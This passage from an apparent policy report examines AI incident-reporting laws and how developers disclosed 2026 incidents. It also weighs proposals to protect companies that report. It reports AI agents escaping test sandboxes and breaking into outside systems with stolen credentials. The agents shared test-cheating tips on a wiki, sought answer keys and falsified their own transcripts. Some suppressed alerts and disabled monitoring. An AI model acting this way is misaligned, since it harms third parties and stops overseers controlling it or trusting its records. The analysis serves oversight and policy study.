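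The EU's maximum fine is much higher. For a developer with $10bn in annual turnover, 3% is $300m, so the expected cost of silence is *p* × $303m and reporting is cheaper once the chance of exposure passes about 1%. Both calculations assume the maximum fine, which regulators rarely impose. Still, the EU could fine a company heavily enough to change its decision even when exposure is unlikely, while California usually couldn't.

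Under the state laws, a company that hides a failure risks more than a fine. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, and according to Carahsoft's summary, the auditors will check whether the company follows its safety framework. An auditor might find a failure that the company hid, which would raise *p* without raising the fine. A company caught hiding an injury would also look much worse to a jury and to its customers.

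### The federal government's voluntary practices

The United States has no general federal law on AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes narrower rules that sometimes apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people of certain breaches of personal data. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour hasn't exposed data, hurt consumers or affected investors.

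In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than the states do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST develops technical standards, the NSA handles intelligence and security, and CISA handles civilian cybersecurity. The agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

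Under their definition, a "control incident" has to involve "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent, and these must undermine the rules or safeguards that its operator relies on to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Neither the operator nor an attacker can have directed the agent to take those actions. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

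The hospital break-in would clearly be a control incident, and so would an agent's escape from its test environment that affected only its developer's servers. Outsiders are least likely to discover that second kind of failure. If a monitor found that the agent had been given a password it shouldn't have, and staff removed the password before the agent used it, that would probably be a near miss. The definition also covers more than hacking. The guidance's examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and misuse of machinery.

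The third part of the definition excludes some serious events. If hidden instructions on a hostile website trick an agent into stealing records, the agencies treat the agent as having been instructed, so this isn't primarily a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident. Engineers may not know at first which type of incident occurred, and they would need the agent's full history to find out.

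The government hasn't defined the idea consistently. When the NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it used a looser definition that refers to actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the announcement might conclude that an escape contained on its own servers doesn't count.

The last three of the guidance's ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance also recommends that companies agree on severity scores beforehand, run drills and give outsiders a way to report problems. The agencies list a standard severity scale as future work, so companies will have to decide for themselves how serious an event must be before they tell anyone.

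Voluntary guidance can't offer a company much legal protection. It can't stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its root-cause analysis, or stop a prosecutor from reading it. It also doesn't penalize companies for not reporting. A company that follows the guidance fully will produce far more evidence about its own mistakes than SB 53 requires, without gaining any more protection.

Under state law, developers could eventually be fined for failing to meet federal standards that began as voluntary. California's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the designated document instead of the state's reporting rules, but it violates SB 53 if it falls short. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. The October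 guidance might not qualify for designation.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The White House took a much less voluntary approach a week before the guidance came out. After Anthropic told the government that its models had used official and other systems without authorisation, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

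The statement applies to all AI companies, but it doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours, identify the office that should receive reports, or specify a penalty. The task force later asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer.

It isn't clear what legal authority the demand has, because it was made in a statement rather than a law. The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, and presidents can put pressure on companies in other ways.

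The task force demanded almost the opposite of blame-free reporting. It told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency" to the public as well as to those affected, so it didn't offer confidentiality. It expected all companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, so it didn't offer immunity either. It also warned that it wouldn't tolerate delays or a failure to take responsibility. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply anyway. But a company that discovers an embarrassing near miss on its own servers has little reason to volunteer it, particularly when nobody has said whether the demand covers near misses.

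It is also unclear how much criminal risk a company takes by reporting. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to prove when an agent acted by itself. Merken and Scarcella think prosecutors could argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. A detailed report of what engineers knew beforehand would help settle that question, possibly against the company.

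### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the bills that would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. As introduced, it would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

Its definition of an incident is much broader than California's. Even if nobody was hurt, it would cover unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. The hospital break-in would almost certainly be reportable. An escape that affected only the developer's servers might be too, depending on what "loss of control" turns out to mean.

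The bill would require companies to report only the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, which is even less detail than California requires. It leaves the rest to later regulations. It would also create a confidential channel open to the public, but the July version had no whistleblower protection. That version also gave the under secretary no power to demand documents, so officials would have no way to force a company to explain a vague report.

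The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the department that receives incident reports could also take a company's main product off the market. A developer might think a suspension unlikely, though, because the threshold for suspension is much higher than the threshold for reporting.

The July version would also have replaced the state reporting laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws. Companies might then have to report the same failure to several governments, each with its own deadline and rules about who may read the report.

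The same article describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Greater liability would discourage companies from reporting failures because it would make them more expensive to admit. But the evaluators would make failures harder to hide, and if they were likely to find most of them anyway, companies might as well report them.

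Merken and Scarcella describe another bill, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

### China and other countries

China's reporting duties come mainly from broader rules on online services and cybersecurity. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty applies more to generated content than to actions taken by AI agents.

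A break-in by an AI agent is more likely to fall under China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025. Most network operators must report a sufficiently serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. These deadlines are far shorter than any of the American or European ones, so a first report can't contain much analysis.

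The Chinese measures also give more detail than SB 53 on how officials should treat a company that reports. If a company delays or hides a report and serious harm results, officials can punish it more heavily. If the company took reasonable precautions, handled the incident properly and reported as required, they may reduce or waive its liability. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, those who confess should likewise face lighter penalties than those who get caught. But officials decide case by case, and New Zealand's pilots had doubts about similar discretion.

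Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed public information from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of these countries, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

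## How AI companies disclosed the agent incidents of 2026

No US law clearly required AI companies to disclose most of what their agents did in 2026, so the year's incidents show how companies behave when disclosure is largely voluntary. In most incidents, an agent under test left its test environment and used real websites or computer systems without permission. The developers told some of those affected within a day and others only after months. In several cases, a victim, a government or outside researchers told the public before the developer did.

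### Who revealed each incident

The table gives dates for the main incidents, including the Medicare breach. A dash means that the date or detail is unknown or unconfirmed.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Government told | Became public | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: German wiki | About two months, until at least June | — | — | EU, date withheld | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
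| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | — | By 9 October | By 9 October | October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | About 24 September | OpenAI told Australia, whose prime minister told the public |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | EU, date unknown | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | Early October | October | Anthropic |
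| OpenAI: test run by Irregular | — | 29 July, from Irregular | By 4 August | — | 4 August | Irregular told OpenAI, which told the public |
| OpenAI: test run by a UK government institute | From 25 July | 3 August, from the institute | — | The institute noticed on 28 July | 4 August | The institute |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | — | — | — | — | 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic |
| Meta and Google: cybersecurity tests | — | — | — | — | August (Meta); September (Google) | — |

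The dates for the Hugging Face break-in come from OpenAI's technical report on it, and the dates for the two outside testers come from OpenAI (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the wiki incident, and Hoefer describes the visa forms and the police tip.

Merken and Scarcella report that Anthropic's summer incidents began with cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic faulted the models as well, judging that they had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

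Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Where enough dates are known, the delays look like this:

| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to telling the affected party | Start to publication |
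|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 97 days |
| False police tip | About 2 months | Roughly 1 to 2 weeks | Roughly 10 to 14 weeks |
| UK institute's test | 3 days, by the institute | 6 days, from the institute to OpenAI | 10 days |
| Visa forms | — | — | At least 4 months for the first forms |

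Detection took longer than notification in three of the four cases with figures for both. Anthropic didn't know about the police tip for about two months, so a promise of leniency couldn't have led it to report the tip during that time. The UK's AI Security Institute took six days to tell OpenAI what the company's model had done, even though the institute was a government body reporting to the model's developer. It may have needed the time to investigate, but it also had something embarrassing to report, because it hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

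The length of OpenAI's delay in contacting Hugging Face depends on the starting date. OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 May, and on 26 May they used some to create a repository there. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 55 days to contact Hugging Face about its agents' activity. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July break-in.

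### How OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in grew

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. This suggests that the OpenAI staff dealing with Hugging Face didn't yet know that their own company's agents were responsible.

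On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company the next day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By the time OpenAI understood its role, it therefore had little chance of keeping that role secret.

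OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. It identified one of the two models and described the other as a more capable pre-release model. It also explained roughly how they had reached the internet and credited its security team with discovering the activity. In the same post, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" and didn't mention any earlier warnings. A week later, it added that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack.

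The account OpenAI published on 26 August was much less flattering. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet again.

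OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem didn't understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen it in use weeks earlier. Hospital staff overlook many reportable events in a similar way. Legal protection for OpenAI wouldn't have led one team to warn the other, but a clear internal rule might have.

The two documents OpenAI published that day describe the missed warnings slightly differently. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have", which would be much more useful to a plaintiff in a lawsuit. OpenAI also admits in the summary that its current system for monitoring its models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging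 Face, had it been running on these tests.

OpenAI also reported a failure that outsiders would have struggled to discover. In a series of attacks that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, its agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. OpenAI said it included these attacks to give a more complete account, which is unusually candid for a company that could expect lawsuits.

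Other statements were accurate but could mislead. OpenAI repeatedly said that the incident had not affected its customers' data, but Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) describes, gave readers a second account to compare with OpenAI's.

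OpenAI reported the software flaw much sooner than the incident that revealed it. On 6 July, a day after finding the compromised server, it told the software's maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability its agents had exploited. The public learned of the compromised server only after the attack on Hugging Face. Software companies have an established routine for reporting vulnerabilities to each other, but no comparable routine existed for reporting that a company's own agent had found and used one.

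### What METR could check

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

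OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. On the last visit, it gave them a more complete set of transcripts because METR had pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis.

OpenAI wrote in its first post that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. After the investigation, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's August summary also discusses the scoring, but still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. A company that accepted only the first explanation might protect its answer keys better without addressing the agents' main motive.

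METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. Logs are one of the main advantages AI developers have over pilots, who report incidents from memory, but an agent that can alter its logs can mislead an honest company as well as the public.

METR couldn't examine what OpenAI's staff had known and when. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's handling of its investigation. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't confirm the dates needed to judge how promptly OpenAI acted.

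Nolan quotes several critics of these terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups such as METR rely on future access from the developers they investigate.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed at most 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

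METR acknowledged that its findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. NASA faces a similar problem with pilots, but it can receive their reports without an airline's invitation, while METR's access depended on the company whose failure it was studying.

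### The incidents OpenAI kept quiet

Evidence of the wiki incident was openly accessible. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They used the wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. When its moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

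The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published its findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day, after a Reuters report (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

OpenAI had probably known about the incident for some time. The researchers found that the agents stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this did not fully address the allegation about executives. It also did not say when it had learned of the incident, so outsiders cannot work out how long it waited to disclose it.

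OpenAI explained that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security breach. This is a fair point about a case in which agents mostly filled an abandoned website with messages, but a less persuasive explanation for OpenAI's silence towards Congress. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

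OpenAI also had the Medicare breach on record by 12 August, two weeks before its long report on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have had a good reason not to mention the breach in that report, because announcing it before telling Australia could have alerted criminals to a vulnerable government website. But that wouldn't justify waiting until September to tell Australia privately.

The best estimate of how much OpenAI left unpublished comes from a lawsuit. According to Xinhua, California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. By these figures, OpenAI publicly reported at most about 34% of the failures it detected, the share called *r* in the earlier formula for the number of reports.

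Few other AI companies' reporting can be measured even this roughly. But the figure comes from an opponent in court, and it is unclear how similar the 80 incidents were. OpenAI may have privately told the people affected by some of the others, and the figure excludes incidents that OpenAI never detected.

### What officials required

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

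The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had also received a report on the wiki incident, but it wouldn't say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI was willing to tell a regulator in confidence about something it was keeping from the public. If it arrived afterwards, public exposure probably prompted it.

OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant site full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into any category in the EU's code of practice. An early report would suggest that OpenAI preferred to be cautious with a regulator that can impose very large fines.

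### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. He relied on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it didn't matter that the break-in had been too minor to report under SB 53.

The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The orders Bonta wants could cost much more, because they would force the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

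Part of California's case against OpenAI rests on the company's own disclosures. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI, which had received a subpoena from Bonta's office on 30 September. The complaint also cites two OpenAI publications, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In November, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

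The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" before the attack. OpenAI's August report is the most detailed public account of those signs. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that candid reports help prosecutors.

But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, and of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta could probably have sued over the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's reports, since the victim had announced it first. But without them, his office would have had much more trouble finding out about agents that disabled OpenAI's internal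 monitoring.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's report says that its own monitoring detected the misbehaviour and that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, it needed Hugging Face's help to connect the misbehaviour to the break-in. METR's review didn't cover OpenAI's detection or response, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

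OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address that problem. If prosecutors pursue only the companies that publish the most, others will have a reason to publish less. One lawsuit can't establish that prosecutors are doing this, particularly when it concerns the largest known attack of the year. Well before November, fifteen states had already demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the break-in, according to The Next Web.

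### Criticism of Anthropic and dismissals at OpenAI

Anthropic's disclosures in October were closer to voluntary self-reporting. Between May and August, a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's live website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. Anthropic told the government. The department said it had processed none of the forms and that the model had not compromised the department's systems. The forms caused little harm, and Anthropic could plausibly have said nothing.

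The Philadelphia police responded more harshly to the false tip they received, criticising a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Nearly all of this delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, but that made little difference to the police. Better monitoring would have done more than faster reporting to prevent this complaint. Anthropic's disclosures also prompted the White House to demand immediate reporting.

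On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

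The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to tell an outside evaluator something important, and outsiders don't know what information was involved. The dispute could make other employees more careful whoever was right. SB 53 probably wouldn't reassure them, because its whistleblower protection doesn't extend to reports made to a private organisation such as METR. Staff may therefore be unsure what they can tell outside investigators, even those their company has invited.

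### Why the companies spoke up

Several of OpenAI's disclosures came when they did because others already had much of the evidence, as the formula for reporting decisions predicts. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI announced its role in it. OpenAI admitted the wiki incident a day after researchers published their report. Outside testers already knew about the two incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August.

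That explanation is weaker for incidents that nobody had connected to a developer. Australia hadn't noticed the Medicare breach, and there is no sign that the State Department or the Philadelphia police had traced anything to Anthropic. But they had the records, and the Nightingale Collective had just shown that outsiders could identify a company's agents from the traces they left. Anthropic's October disclosures came about a month later. The company may have decided that exposure had become more likely, but it may also have found the incidents only because it had started looking harder.

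A legal duty can't explain much of what companies disclosed in the United States. For example, Hoefer's account doesn't indicate that a reporting law required Anthropic to contact the police in Philadelphia. A legal duty better explains OpenAI's reports to the EU.

Concern for its reputation could lead a company to disclose an incident or to stay silent. OpenAI's July announcement described a partnership with Hugging Face and included a friendly quotation from its chief executive, which must have been better publicity than being named by the victim. The same concern may have encouraged OpenAI to stay silent about the wiki incident, which was embarrassing and involved no partner.

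Both companies were also planning to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed for its offering by 27 October, less than three weeks after the White House responded to its disclosures. An automated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes OpenAI as preparing for a major offering in August. Investors can sue a company that hides important problems when it sells them shares, so a company has reason to reveal serious incidents before a sale. The evidence for this motive is mostly timing, however. OpenAI was preparing its offering while it stayed silent about the wiki, and a false police tip is unlikely to affect the value of a company as large as Anthropic.

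Concern for safety probably played some part in OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI warned JFrog within a day, gave METR more access than it had first planned, and described attacks on its own systems that outsiders hadn't reported. But if openness had generally guided its decisions, it would have told Australia sooner and answered Congress's question about other incidents. Exposure better explains when OpenAI disclosed incidents, though safety norms help explain how much it then disclosed.

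None of these companies was promised immunity for reporting, so some disclosure happens without it. But these incidents can't show how many of the other 50 or more losses of control OpenAI would have published with immunity.

### Whether the companies have become more open

OpenAI published more after the wiki incident. It had promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally. The October report on agents that could disable monitoring followed.

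The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to publish. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that a change in the law would be more durable. About a week after the framework came out, Australians learned about the Medicare breach from their prime minister.

More reports also don't necessarily mean more candour, because both companies searched old test records during the summer and autumn and so had more incidents to report. OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents, so it could publish many more reports and still not disclose most of what it had found.

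It is too early to say whether the lawsuit and the firings will make companies more or less open. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, and new incidents may take months to come to light. One sign will be whether OpenAI publishes the incidents it has so far described only to the attorney general. Another will be the time between detecting an incident and telling those affected, which companies do not yet publish consistently. If reports become shorter or rarer while victims and researchers keep finding new incidents, fear of punishment will be a more convincing explanation than it is now.

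## Proposals to protect companies that report, and the objections

AI companies disclosed some of their agents' misbehaviour in 2026 without being promised leniency, but OpenAI seems to have left more than 50 incidents unpublished. Researchers, an industry alliance and a member of Congress have proposed ways to get fuller reports. Most of the proposals would keep reports confidential, but few would stop a regulator or a plaintiff from using a report against the company that wrote it.

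### An exchange without immunity

The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Hugging Face helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

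Members would report certain near misses and any case in which an AI system entered an outside system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a line from the draft that would have applied to Anthropic's summer incidents: "Believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident". Members would still have to report such an incident.

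The draft sets several deadlines:

- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish preliminary findings within 30 days, if security and legal constraints allow.
- They give an update on repairs within 90 days.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If it had belonged to SAFE and the reporting period had started that day, its confidential report would have been due on 18 August, more than three weeks before it told Australia.

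SAFE would offer confidentiality but no legal protection. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to *flight recorders without immunity* by the software company TinyFish. Members would also have to preserve prompts, credentials and records of the tools an agent used. An Nvidia executive compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder, but TinyFish points out that a plaintiff could demand them in discovery.

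Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance, so two of the companies with the most to report haven't agreed to anything. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity's habit of sharing threat information, which is mostly about attacks by other people. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September.

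### Proposals that offer more

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving different readers different versions of a report. If a developer found that its model could write malware that antivirus software misses, the government would learn the developer's name and how it trained the model. Competitors and outside experts would learn about the danger and the safeguards, but the developer could stay anonymous to them if the finding might damage its reputation. Only developers that contributed reports would receive other developers' reports.

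Developers might also pay a bond when they joined and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. This would be hard to enforce if a developer hid a failure, because whoever held the bond would have to find out. If reporting became a legal duty, Kolt and colleagues would add a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They don't say whether the safe harbour would cover liability for the failure itself. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, which the scheme would protect.

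GovAI recommends broader reporting duties that cover near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and outsiders would investigate serious cases. Agents should also be easier to trace to their developers. The researchers who exposed OpenAI's agents on the German wiki relied partly on account names, which a more careful agent could have avoided. These measures would make it riskier for companies to hide failures, while a pilot safe harbour would reward those that reported early and candidly.

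The most detailed legal protection is in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran. Developers of designated models would have seven days to report behaviour such as evading human oversight. They would also have to report some near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm, such as an agent stealing a power company's password that happened to have expired that morning.

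Under Moran's bill, nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer or demand it in discovery, and no government could base enforcement on it. The same protection would cover documents created solely to prepare the report. The bill wouldn't waive penalties, and the developer would remain liable for the incident if someone could prove the case from independent information. Unlike ASRS, the bill has no exception for crimes, so even a criminal court couldn't use the report.

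*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, and members of the public could report harm themselves. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. The paper argues that hospitals' voluntary schemes miss too many incidents, while compulsory schemes miss whatever falls outside the legal definition of an incident. Its recommendations don't include protection from liability.

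A simpler idea is a voluntary reporting hub at NIST, the US standards agency. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, estimated its cost at $10m to $25m a year. Reporters could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff, and contributors might get earlier or fuller access to other reports. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, also called for employees to be protected from retaliation. However, Croxton and colleagues suggest that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department, while taking unspecified steps to minimise retribution. A company's lawyers would want to know those steps before approving a report.

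| Proposal | Duty to report | Protection for the company | What could still hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Members agree to report | Confidentiality | Fines, lawsuits and its own logs |
| Kolt and colleagues | Voluntary or compulsory | Anonymity among competitors; safe harbour if compulsory | Sanctions for misreporting |
| GovAI | Compulsory, including near misses | Pilot safe harbour for candid, early reports | Independent investigation |
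| Dixon and Frase | Compulsory and voluntary | No shield from liability | Fines, lawsuits and public reports |
| NIST hub | Voluntary | Only hub staff know who reported | Lawsuits; referral to other agencies |
| Moran's bill | Compulsory | Bar on using the report | Liability proved from other evidence |

### How a conditional safe harbour could work

None of these proposals includes a complete safe harbour with conditions. The example below combines the evidence bar in Moran's bill with a waiver like the EPA's.

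On a Monday, an agent escapes from a developer's test environment, enters an online bookshop's server and deletes some orders, which costs the shop $40,000. The developer's monitor catches it that evening. Staff stop the agent, save its logs where nobody can alter them, and tell the shop the next morning. On Thursday the developer reports to the regulator that an engineer had left a network connection open and nobody had checked it.

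| Issue | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine for the break-in | The regulator waives it |
| The report's account of the engineer's mistake | Nobody can use it against the developer in court or enforcement |
| The shop's $40,000 loss | The developer pays |
| Logs, emails and witnesses | The shop and the regulator can use them |
| Recklessness, such as ignoring two earlier escapes through the same connection | The developer loses the waiver, but the regulator has to prove recklessness without the report |
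| Concealment, such as deleting logs or leaving out a second victim | The developer loses the waiver and pays an extra penalty, and the regulator can use the report to prove that it was false |

The last exception is necessary because the report itself may be the best evidence that it was dishonest. Moran's bill similarly allows the government to use a report to enforce the duty to report.

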